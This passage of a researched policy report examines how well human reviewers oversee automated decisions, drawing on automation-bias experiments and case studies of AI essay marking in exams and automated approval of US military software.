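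The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In over 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer would. The table compares accuracy in Skitka's flight simulation with accuracy on two tasks from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues included.

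| Task | Machine alone | Person alone | Person with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight | 88% | 84% | 89% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on the hotel reviews and the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the machine only if they are good at the task themselves. This is a long-term problem for human review, because AI will overtake the reviewers at more tasks as it improves.

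An October 2026 update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not measure the AI alone. AI agents carried out the update and may have made errors in selecting papers or extracting results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the agreement with the earlier work suggests that the problem was not limited to older AI.

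Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. In code review, for example, an analyser could look for memory errors while an engineer checked whether the specification missed a hazard. Dividing the work may not have caused the better results, since the experiments that did so also differed in other ways.

Experts have similar trouble combining their own judgement with a machine's. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which showing AI predictions to professional radiologists did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's view and their own as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same image. Information that the AI lacked did help them. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists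 can overcome these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI advice.

Essay reviewers rarely have information that the machine lacks, because both work from the same text. An authorising official often has more information than the machine, such as how urgently a unit needs the software or what else runs on the network.

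### Green's case against relying on oversight

Laws often let governments use an algorithm only if a person oversees it. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that a person be free to overrule the machine, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that people mostly cannot.

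An organisation can easily evade a ban on purely automated decisions by having a person approve every one. Letting people overrule an algorithm helps only if they overrule it in the right cases, and Green cites many studies in which they did not. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and some were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. None of the policies defined meaningful oversight. Those that described it often called for explanations of the algorithm's output, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong answers more.

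Expecting human reviewers to catch a machine's errors may be unreasonable. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green says judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

Green also argues that if reviewers cannot do the job, requiring them makes a faulty tool look safe, gives the agency a reason to adopt it, and leaves the reviewer to take the blame. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing if they exercised their own discretion, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that courts have no reason to use a score that must not change a sentence, and that the court's safeguard has failed if the score does change sentences. He thinks an algorithm that people must often overrule should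 be improved or withdrawn.

Green does not want to leave every decision to machines. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval. By that standard, the Pentagon's rule that a person must approve AI-generated changes to critical functions would not be enough without evidence that the people approving them catch faults.

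Green's evidence is weaker for some kinds of essay and software review. Many of his examples are predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. But a reviewer can check whether an essay answers the question, or run an input that is supposed to crash a program. The bird experiment also shows that people can correct a machine when they are better at the task. Green's objection is strongest where a reviewer has no better information than the machine and cannot test its answer, as in most disagreements about a borderline essay.

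### Blind and displayed review

In blind review, the reviewer judges the case without seeing the machine's answer, and someone then compares the two answers. In displayed review, the reviewer sees the machine's answer and decides whether to approve it. Blind review takes longer because the reviewer has to do the whole task, but its results are much easier to interpret.

Suppose a machine gives 5 to work that deserves 8. If reviewers who see the mark behave like the Greek teachers, the final mark will still be about 1.6 points too low. Averaging the machine's 5 with a blind reviewer's 8 gives 6.5, which is hardly closer, but the three-point gap would send the work to a third marker under an exam board's usual rule. A reviewer who had seen the 5 might have given about 6.5, and the board might treat that 1.5-point gap as ordinary disagreement.

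Agreement is also better evidence that the machine's mark is right when the reviewer hasn't seen that mark. A reviewer who sees the mark and agrees with it may have checked the essay carefully or barely looked, so an organisation cannot estimate the machine's error rate by counting how often such reviewers overrule it. Reviewers in sampled review should therefore not see the machine's mark before giving their own.

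A less demanding compromise is to show the machine's answer only after the reviewer has recorded their own, and then let them change it. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms. It doesn't remove the machine's influence. When Kahn and colleagues used this order, members of the public still switched to about 18 percent of the AI's wrong answers. But the first judgement stays on record, so an auditor can see whether the machine's answer changed it for better or worse.

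In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the same quantity from tissue images with and without AI, and the researchers counted the cases in which an expert was right alone but wrong with the AI. This separates errors that the AI introduced from those the expert would have made anyway.

### Training, planted errors and time

Telling people to be careful achieves little. Skitka had 144 more students do the flight simulation, alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some that people tend to rely too much on such aids and make particular kinds of error. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. The students who learned about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those who learned that they must check and 3.84 for those who learned only that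 they could. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member made a difference, and none of the measures reduced the number of missed events.

These results give organisations reason to doubt that adding a second signature or a tick-box will catch machine errors. Specific training seems more useful, though even the best-trained students followed over 40 percent of the wrong instructions. In a more recent experiment, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of people who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82 percent of the others. This is weaker evidence, because a warning may make people more likely to say they noticed errors whether or not they did.

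Planted errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention. Exam boards already monitor human markers with pre-marked essays. They could also attach wrong machine marks to some essays and count how many the reviewers correct, as long as staff remove the wrong marks before results go out. If reviewers correct about 60 percent, a board would need roughly 90 planted errors to measure that share to within 10 percentage points. A software office could plant known defects in the same way.

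Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers who almost never see a mistake may stop looking for one. This evidence does not come from planted errors in marking or software approval, so a board would have to test the effect on its own reviewers.

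There is less direct evidence on time and workload. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often on the harder images. Those images had both a shorter time limit and a more heavily hidden aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

Workload alone can make careful review impossible. If an official renews the authorisations of 300 systems every three years, and each system has 300 security controls, checking every control would mean reviewing nearly 600 findings a week. Even with no other duties, the official would have about four minutes for each. Staff can share the work, but checking a sample carefully may reveal more than checking everything quickly.

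Extra time helps only if reviewers use it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI appeared confident. Displaying an AI's confidence may therefore discourage reviewers from looking for errors in its confident judgements.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose a machine gets a share e of its judgements wrong. A reviewer corrects a share q of the wrong judgements but also spoils a share f of the right ones. The error rate after review is

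e(1 − q) + (1 − e)f

The first part consists of errors that the reviewer missed, and the second of errors that the reviewer introduced. Review reduces the total only if eq is greater than (1 − e)f, which is the same as

e > f / (q + f)

If the reviewer corrects 60 percent of errors and spoils 1 percent of correct judgements, the break-even point is 0.01 / 0.61, or about 1.6 percent:

| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review |
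|---|---|
| 20% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 3.0% |
| 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 1.2% |

In Skitka's first experiment, the aid was wrong on 12 of the 100 events, so e was 0.12. On average, the students got 5.64 of those 12 right, which makes q 0.47, and 4.97 of the other 88 wrong, which makes f about 0.056. The break-even point was therefore nearly 11 percent, and the students reduced the error rate only from 12 percent to 11.3 percent. If the aid had been wrong 5 percent of the time and the students had behaved in the same way, they would have raised the error rate to about 8 percent.

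q may fall as the machine improves, because reviewers who see fewer errors become less watchful and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. If q dropped from 0.6 to 0.3 in the first example, the break-even point would rise from 1.6 to 3.2 percent. An organisation that measured q when the machine was new should therefore measure it again after an upgrade.

For essays, the correct levels that reviewers change to wrong ones may matter more than the errors they miss. The best French marking engine was slightly more accurate than individual raters, so a rater who always replaced the engine's level with their own would have made the results slightly worse, even though a third of the engine's levels were wrong. Review would work better if raters changed only the levels they had strong reason to think wrong, or if several raters decided together.

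The formula also favours review by exception if the machine flags the right cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 software releases, most of the checker's flags were false alarms, so almost any competent reviewer of the flagged releases would improve the results. Only two of the 933 releases that the checker passed were defective. If a reviewer of those 933 caught 60 percent of defects and wrongly blocked 1 percent of sound releases, they would, on average, stop 1.2 defective releases and block about nine sound ones. The number of errors would rise from two to about ten.

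But the formula gives all errors equal weight. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, reviewing the 933 releases would still be worthwhile if letting a defective release through did more than about eight times as much harm as blocking a sound one. It probably would for flight-control software, unless the blocked release contained an urgent safety fix, but it might not for a payroll program.

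## Automated marking in schools, exams and universities

Organisations that mark large numbers of essays differ widely in their use of human review. England does not allow AI to decide a mark in a regulated qualification. Texas lets a machine mark about three-quarters of the written answers in its state tests without a person seeing them, and some English-language tests have used software for all their marking. The records of these programmes include faults, appeals and savings that agreement studies cannot show, but errors are usually recorded only if someone looked for them.

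### England's rule

In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to the roughly 240 awarding organisations it regulates, which set and mark qualifications in England, to say that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained in its policy on AI that the rules require human judgement in marking, and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make results unfair. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, traces the requirement to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person". The ban therefore also covers work that colleges mark themselves. It does not cover ordinary homework, for which government guidance accepts AI marking if teachers check the results.

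The policy is less clear about how much a person must do. Ofqual's definition of an assessor includes someone who reviews marking, so an exam board might argue that an examiner who approves a machine's marks counts as one. Williamson, in the working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, takes the stricter view that using AI as the "sole or primary marker" would break the rules. But she leaves open whether a board could meet the oversight requirement by having experts monitor statistics on the machine's marks without reading individual scripts.

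Williamson finds no general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications and asks for evidence from each one. Gathering this evidence is expensive in England because exam boards write new questions every year and rarely try them on students first. According to one study she cites, people should mark some answers to every new question before anyone relies on the machine to mark it, though this would remove much of the saving. An English-language test that sets the same kinds of task for similar candidates all year can reuse its evidence.

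She also warns about losing expertise. According to Schools Week, England had about 70,000 markers for 15 million scripts in one year, and many of the markers were teachers who took what they learned back to their classrooms. If machines did most of the marking, fewer people would be able to check it or take over when a system failed during an exam season.

Bauckham, the chief regulator, wrote in *Ofqual boss* (2026) that AI was "nowhere near ready" for high-stakes marking. He also told MPs that the appeals system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

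Ofqual revised its AI policy on 16 July 2026. The old summary presented AI mainly as a source of new opportunities in assessment and new risks in coursework. Ofqual now also says that responsible use could improve efficiency and productivity and promote growth. Its five objectives are still fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, reproduces a notice in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* saying that the regulatory approach "remains the same". The revision therefore changed the emphasis but not the rule on sole marking.

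Companies that sell marking technology would like to go further. RM's *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* says some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, an industry body, describes a project in which AI agreed with moderated marks on more than 91 percent of tens of thousands of responses and passed the ones it was less confident about to people. The association does not name the project, describe the questions or say how many responses went to people. If the 91 percent leaves out those responses, it covers only the easier ones.

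Ofqual encourages exam boards to use AI to check human marking. The existing checks are partly manual. Examiners who mark on paper send samples to a senior colleague, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). In 2024 the exam board AQA told a conference that its AI had matched senior examiners' marks on 80 percent of short answers and 65 percent of answers worth six marks. Tes reported that AQA planned to run the system alongside that summer's marking to find problems in time to fix them. At those rates, flagging every mismatch would send over a third of the six-mark answers back to an examiner, so a board would have to flag only the larger differences.

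### European law

Under the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes are classed as high-risk. A provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A school or exam board that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

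None of this requires a person to check every mark. The Act does set a rule of that kind for some uses of remote biometric identification, where at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An exam board could probably meet the duty for essays by reviewing a sample, if the reviewers had the power and time to correct the errors they found.

The Act also exempts some systems that only check work people have already done. Its preamble gives the example of software that compares a teacher's grades with that teacher's usual pattern and flags anomalies. Like Ofqual, the EU is therefore less strict about software that checks human marking than about software that does the marking.

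The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European regulators' guidance gives university admission as an example of such an effect, so a mark that decides a university place could well qualify. The right has exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that need automated decisions, and for decisions that a law authorises. Where consent or a contract is the basis, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

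An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by having someone sign off the results without looking at them. Under the regulators' guidance, human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a machine's mark might count as the decision if examiners almost always accept it.

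Britain has since relaxed its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation tells the person affected and lets them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Ofqual's rule therefore now restricts AI marking in England more tightly than data-protection law does.

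### State tests in Texas and Massachusetts

Programmes outside England use people at quite different points:

| Test | Machine's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Texas state tests | Marks every written answer | Mark about a quarter again |
| Massachusetts state tests | Marks essays | Mark about a tenth again |
| GRE, for graduate admissions | Marks every essay | Mark every essay independently |
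| Duolingo English Test | Marks all answers | Check recordings for cheating |
| PTE Academic, for study and visas | Marks all answers | Since August 2025, also judge parts of some answers |
| New Zealand's school writing test | Marks first | Check scripts near the pass mark |

Texas introduced its scoring engine after redesigning its tests to include many more written answers. The state's education agency trained the engine on about 3,000 answers that people had marked twice. People mark a quarter of the answers again, including those on which the engine has low confidence and a random sample of the rest, so Texas combines review by exception with sampled review. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the state expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year. The state hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and needed fewer than 2,000 in 2024.

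School districts soon complained about the marks. The share of zeros on high-school essays rose sharply in December 2023, when the engine was first used. The agency replied that most students who take the December tests are retaking an exam they have failed. Marking errors and the mix of students could both have contributed to the rise. Having people mark a random sample of those zeros without seeing the engine's score would have shown how many were the engine's mistakes.

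Parents and districts can request rescoring of a test for a $50 fee, which the state waives if the score goes up. The Dallas school district requested rescoring of about 4,600 tests in 2024, and more than 40 percent received a higher score. This is good evidence that many students had lost marks they could have had, but weak evidence of how often the engine is wrong. A district that has to pay for failed requests will pick tests whose scores look too low. Some scores would also have risen on rescoring if people had done all the marking. If two careful markers agree on 60 percent of answers and the second is otherwise equally likely to mark higher or lower, the second will raise the mark on about 20 percent of answers, and a test with several written answers has several chances to gain a mark.

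In July 2025 a third-grade teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, read her students' essays alongside the preliminary results and saw that some scores did not fit the writing. Her district reported the problem to the state. The testing contractor, Cognia, then found a technical fault that had given wrong scores to about 1,400 of roughly 750,000 essays, and re-marked the affected essays before the final results. One essay's score rose from zero to six out of seven.

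The state already had people read about a tenth of the machine-marked essays. If that tenth was random and the fault was present at the time, they would have seen about 140 of the wrongly scored essays. But 140 errors among 75,000 essays would barely change the overall rate of agreement between machine and reader, which is what a contractor normally monitors. To find the fault, someone had to look at the individual essays where the two scores differed most. Planting essays with known marks would not have helped much. If a fault affects about one essay in 540, a testing company would need to plant roughly 1,600 essays for a 95 percent chance that the fault affects at least one.

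The teacher could find the error because the state let schools see the essays and scores before the results were final. She also knew what her students could do, and neither the machine nor an anonymous examiner would have had that information.

### Admissions and language tests

On the GRE, a test for entry to graduate school, a trained person and e-rater, the engine described earlier, both mark each essay. If the two marks are close, the candidate receives their average. If not, a second person marks the essay and the candidate receives the average of the two human marks. The machine replaces the second marker in ordinary double marking, which saves up to half the human work. No candidate's mark depends on the machine alone, and the machine doesn't influence the first person's mark. The GMAT, a test for business schools, used a similar pairing until it dropped its essay.

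People had also marked every essay, so researchers at the company that runs the GRE could compare human and machine marks for each group of candidates. In 2012 Brent Bridgeman and colleagues reported that e-rater tended to give candidates from mainland China higher marks than people did, and African American candidates lower ones. A programme in which people review only the doubtful cases would have had much less data for this comparison.

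Tests of English as a foreign language are the most automated. Candidates pay for a quick result, the tasks are short, and the companies have many marked answers to train on. A wrong mark can still have serious consequences. In 2017 Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet who wanted to stay in Australia, took PTE Academic, a computer-marked test from the education company Pearson. She was a native English speaker with two degrees, but she scored 74 for oral fluency and needed 79 for her visa application. Pearson defended its scoring and pointed out that the immigration authorities had chosen a demanding threshold.

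Her case became well known because the result looked absurd. The engine may still have scored her recording correctly, since a fluent speaker can hesitate in a test. Several people would have had to mark the recording to settle this. A candidate whose first language was Korean or Arabic could have lost the same five points without anyone finding it strange.

In August 2025, years after introducing machine marking, Pearson brought people back into part of the process. It was responding to candidates who memorise general-purpose answers and fit them to whatever question comes up. Such answers can sound fluent and still say almost nothing about the question. An organisation that tests its marking engine only at the start would miss this kind of change in candidates' behaviour.

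### Australia and New Zealand

Australia rejected automated marking for NAPLAN, its national literacy and numeracy test for school pupils, before using it. The authority that runs NAPLAN planned to have software mark the writing when the tests moved online. In 2015 it published a study in which four marking systems agreed with human markers about as well as the human markers agreed with each other. A teachers' union then commissioned a report from Les Perelman, the critic behind the BABEL essay generator. He objected that the study was too narrow and had not examined whether pupils could fool the software, and he opposed using the software even alongside one human marker. Education ministers abandoned the plan around the start of 2018.

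The software had never marked a live test, so the ministers were not responding to wrong marks. Their decision shows that evidence of agreement did not persuade teachers and politicians, but not whether the software would have failed.

New Zealand's qualifications authority, by contrast, uses software to mark the writing test that students must pass to gain the NCEA, the country's main school qualification. A union has warned of the risks, and the Otago Daily Times used the union's position as the headline of its report, *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*. People still decide many of the borderline cases, so the authority and the union could both claim that the current arrangement supports them.

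Checking essays near the pass mark makes sense for a test that students either pass or fail, since a small error there can change the result. But it relies on the machine's errors being small. If an essay deserved a comfortable pass but received a zero, as could have happened in Massachusetts, nobody would check it because its score would be far below the pass mark. Checking a random sample from the whole range of scores would catch some of these errors. Requiring a person to read every zero would also catch some, and would take little time if zeros are rare.

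### The Jisc university trial

Universities have the most freedom to experiment, because Ofqual does not regulate their degrees. Jisc, which supports technology in British universities and colleges, ran a trial in which a selected group of them used AI tools for marking and feedback. It placed few restrictions on their use, but required human oversight wherever AI marked students' work. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds* (2026) reported the initial findings, which Jisc published on 21 May.

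Keeping that oversight was harder than expected and might not save academics any time. Jisc found a risk that academics would follow the AI's feedback without questioning it, or glance at the essay and the feedback before clicking "next". It did not blame laziness alone, because the universities wanted to reduce workload, which requires academics to trust the AI to some extent. If they have to study each essay and its feedback closely, Jisc asked, "what is the purpose of using AI at all?"

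A hypothetical example shows how tempting it is for reviewers to skim. Suppose an essay takes 20 minutes to mark: 12 to read, and 8 to choose a mark and write feedback. If an AI drafts the mark and feedback, a careful reviewer still needs 12 minutes to read the essay, and perhaps 5 to check the draft against it. That saves 3 minutes per essay, or 10 hours for a class of 200. A reviewer who skims the essay and draft in 4 minutes saves 53 hours, and the university's records would show 200 reviewed essays in either case.

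The size of any real time saving remains uncertain. The findings are early and mostly qualitative, and institutions are hard to compare because they use different tools in different ways. To measure the saving, a university could randomly assign essays to ordinary or AI-assisted marking, time both, and have other examiners mark a sample from each group to check whether faster marking was also more careless.

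Tom Moule, who leads Jisc's work on AI, suggested that the benefit may be better feedback for the same effort. An academic would read the essay and make notes before seeing the AI's draft, then concentrate on the essay's overall quality while the AI dealt with the individual criteria and wrote up the comments. This fits the experimental evidence, because the academic forms a judgement first and does a different job from the AI. It also loses most of the time saving, since someone still reads every essay. Jisc considers the tools better suited to feedback during a course than to final marks.

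Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) says students are usually "vehemently opposed" to lecturers marking with AI.

### Errors that never reach the record

Often the only figure an organisation has to show that its marking works is a low number of successful appeals, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a machine marks 100,000 essays, 5,000 of them too low and 5,000 too high. If a tenth of the students marked too low appeal and all of them win, the record will show corrections to 500 essays, or 0.5 percent, although the true error rate is 10 percent.

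The number of appeals also depends on who can afford them, who knows how to make them and what the rules allow. Dallas, unlike a single family, had staff to choose thousands of tests to challenge. In England and Wales, the independent body that hears university students' complaints cannot rule on academic judgement, so its records are unlikely to include disputes in which a student simply thinks an essay deserved a higher mark.

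Bias against a group is even less likely to be noticed, because each student sees only one mark. The GRE comparison was possible because the company held human and machine marks for everyone. Texas could make a similar comparison using the answers randomly chosen for human marking, provided that the markers have not seen the engine's scores. The agency would have to report those results separately from the results for answers the engine flagged. Combining them would make the engine look worse than it is, because the flagged answers are the difficult ones, while leaving out flagged answers altogether would make it look better than it is.

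## Automated approval of military software

Texas and the GRE keep human marks alongside machine marks, so comparing the two can reveal some marking errors. US military programmes that automate software approval have published little except time savings. None appears to have released how often its tools pass defective software, which is the figure an authorising official most needs. Officials' statements and the programmes' documents show which judgements software makes and which a person must still sign.

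### Software Fast Track

In an April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Secure Software*, Arrington gave Pentagon officials 90 days to design a quicker approval scheme called Software Fast Track. The memo called for risk decisions led by the federal government and did not mention AI.

In public, Arrington went much further. She wanted each supplier to upload software bills of materials, which list the components inside a program, for both the test version and the working version. An outside firm would supply a third list. AI tools would review the data "instead of waiting for a human", she said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Acting Pentagon CIO Signing Off on New, Faster Cyber Rules for Contractors*, and software that passed would receive a provisional ATO. MeriTalk reported that she later told suppliers that if everything met the requirements, "we won't have to wait on a human to review it".

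If the lists didn't match, her office would validate all the data, according to DefenseScoop. Suppose a supplier's list names the current version of a logging library, but the outside firm finds an older version with a known flaw. Comparing the lists would expose the problem. But even if the lists match, the supplier's own code could contain mistakes, because a bill of materials lists a program's components without describing what the program does.

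Carpenter (2025) presented a more conventional plan that July in *DoD CIO's Software Fast Track (SWFT) Initiative*. Suppliers would submit evidence, an accredited outside assessor would examine it, the department would approve the software, and automated monitoring would follow. The slide has a box for the department's approval but does not show whether a person or a program would give it.

*SWFT Industry Feedback Highlight Challenges, Opportunities in Pentagon's Software Security Initiative* (Collins, 2025) reports that the department received more than 500 responses from industry and published a summary in December 2025. By then, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*, the scheme was changing from a 90-day sprint into a permanent programme. There appears to be no public information on how many ATOs it has produced,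 or whether AI has granted any without a person's decision.

### Approving the pipeline instead of each release

Some software already reaches military networks without an official approving each version. In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained a continuous ATO. Under this arrangement, an official authorises the pipeline, the automated series of steps that builds, tests and releases a program. Developers can then release any update that passes those steps. In 2024 the Pentagon set department-wide criteria for continuous ATOs, including constant monitoring and active defence against attacks. Carroll points out that these reforms made updates much faster but did not make the first ATO easier to get.

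Under this arrangement, a person approves the rule and software applies it. The U.S. Army's *Army Development, Security, and Operations Pipeline Certification* (2024) requires certified pipelines to have control gates, which are automatic checks that a release must pass. The thresholds can vary with the mission and the official's tolerance of risk. One pipeline might block every release with a known serious flaw while another allows up to five, so the same program could fail in the first and pass in the second. If a team loosened a threshold to meet a deadline, every later release would still show a pass, so an auditor would need a record of the thresholds as well as the results.

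The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct of September 2025 extends this approach. Its ten principles include automation, continuous monitoring and a short list of critical controls, but none of them lets software decide whether to accept a risk. Carroll considers it the most comprehensive reform so far, but too new to assess. She expects it to work best for cloud-hosted applications and doubts that it will help much with equipment such as drone swarms.

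### AI agents for the paperwork

In 2026 the department began testing AI agents on parts of the ATO process. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks for which people now type "massive pages of documents", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. He said the process can take two years, by which time an AI model is out of date. The article gives no results from the pilot.

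Using a model to draft approval packages could weaken the official's judgement, even though drafting is a much smaller task than accepting a risk and the official still signs. Officials already tend to approve packages that look familiar, and once a model writes every package, a careless office's paperwork will look as good as a careful one's. To compensate, an official could have staff test a random sample of the described controls on the real system.

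### Project Gatekeeper

The Army has gone furthest in automating checks on the code itself. *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours* (Wills, 2026) described a pipeline built by Army Cyber Command. Anyone with a military identity card can upload software to it, and an automated assessment produces a report for security officials in about five minutes. Approval time fell from seven months to an average of two hours. One of the developers said that a contact-tracing app had once spent six months in security review because of a one-line code change.

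The account is an Army news story and gives no error rates. It also doesn't specify how many programs the two-hour average covers, or whether they were as complicated as those that took seven months. Officials still make the decision, but the project's research lead said that if all the lights are green, software is "trusted to be secure enough" for most Army systems at any classification level. An official who hears that has little reason to read the report closely.

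Project Gatekeeper offers a similar service to companies that want to sell software to the Army. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Army is Launching AI-Powered, Commercial-Facing DevSecOps Platform* that the Army lacks the staff to sponsor every vendor's product. *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that some Army organisations will not talk to a vendor without an ATO. Gatekeeper lets a company submit code in an isolated environment before it has a contract. Chiulli wants the company to receive a "green check mark" within minutes. Officials told Lawrence that they were making the process more accessible without lowering the security requirements.

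Project Gatekeeper went live on 23 October 2026. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that only vendors with a military identity card could use it at first, and that the Army planned to add AI models later. The models would strengthen the existing security tools, combine their reports and help decide which flaws to fix first. Four weeks after the launch, the Army still hadn't added them. *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* (Harper, 2026) reported that Chiulli expected to do so in the next quarter, starting with OpenAI. He did not want to pay for a model to repeat checks that ordinary tools already do well. Gatekeeper's first green checks therefore came from conventional automated tools, although early coverage described it as AI vetting.

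Chiulli called a green check "first initial vetting", after which the code can move into a secure environment for sensitive unclassified work, but it is not an ATO. An ATO covers the software together with the people who will use it, their procedures and their mission, so the same software usually needs another ATO for a different mission, as Carroll notes. Gatekeeper's tools examine the program but not the unit that will use it, so a mapping program might pass every scan and still be a poor risk for a unit that plans to load it with the positions of its own troops.

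The plan to let companies resubmit code freely would help them fix flaws early and cheaply. Once language models are involved, however, resubmission could also weaken the check, because a model may miss a flaw on one run that it caught on another. Suppose a model catches a flaw on 90 percent of runs, independently each time. A company that submitted the unchanged code ten times would have a 65 percent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Harper reports that Chiulli wants companies to pay for the AI scanning through their own accounts and to be the only ones who can see the logs. That protects trade secrets, but if the Army sees only the final pass, it cannot know that nine earlier runs found a problem. The Army could keep a record of every flag without publishing the code.

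Chiulli is also asking the other services to accept Gatekeeper's results. That would save vendors much repeated work, but any flaw the tools miss would reach more networks.

Iron Bank, an Air Force store of more than 1,500 mostly commercial software packages, scans each package and already gives a risk assessment instead of a simple pass or fail. "We put insecure software in production all the time," a Pentagon official said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Expands DevSecOps to Accelerate Software Deployment*, adding that the staff attach caveats and control where it runs. A caveat requires someone to decide whether it matters for a particular use, a judgement that a green check can discourage.

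As of late November 2026, the programmes divided the work as follows:

| Programme | What software does | What an official decides | Public results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Fast Track | Analyses component lists, under the 2025 plan | Accepts the risk, according to the founding memo | Summary of industry's views |
| Continuous ATO | Releases updates that pass set checks | Authorises the pipeline and its thresholds | Reports of faster updates |
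| Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct | Monitors controls | Accepts the risk | None yet |
| AI agents for paperwork | Draft compliance documents | Issues the ATO | None |
| Army Cyber Command's pipeline | Scans code and writes a report | Approves the software | Seven months cut to two hours |
| Project Gatekeeper | Scans vendors' code and gives a green check | Authorises its use for a mission | None |

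### What Instruction 8430.01 requires

The Department of War's general rules on these tools are in Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), which took effect on 8 September. Paragraph 3.6 contains the rule, mentioned earlier, on human approval of AI-generated changes to critical functions. It also treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and keeps developers fully accountable for it.

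The rule in paragraph 3.6 applies to code that AI has written, not to an AI system's verdict on code. If an AI rewrites the part of a program that checks passwords, a person has to approve the change. If an engineer writes the same code and an AI reviewer passes it, the rule doesn't apply, although a mistake would do just as much harm. A company could submit entirely human-written software to a tool like Gatekeeper, and the rule would not require anyone to check the tool's verdict.

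Someone must also decide which functions are critical. Encryption plainly is. A font change on a map display could also affect safety if it leaves a pilot unable to tell a 3 from an 8 in an altitude. A developer who classes that change as cosmetic removes the requirement for human approval without openly breaking the rule.

Other parts of the instruction are relevant to AI verdicts. For each "AI-enabled capability", military organisations must set measurable performance benchmarks, confirm that the results are satisfactory before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards. An AI tool that judges code is presumably such a capability, so its benchmarks should include the share of known defects it misses. However, the instruction lets organisations choose the measures and does not require publication. Organisations must also record which models and versions they used to generate or test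 software. If a model was later found to miss a type of flaw, officials could use those records to find every program it had passed.

Elsewhere the instruction directs organisations to automate testing, security scanning and compliance checks as far as practical, and to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. All software on the department's networks must come with machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how its developers built it and how secure it is. Authorising officials must accept this standard evidence from one another instead of repeating assessments.

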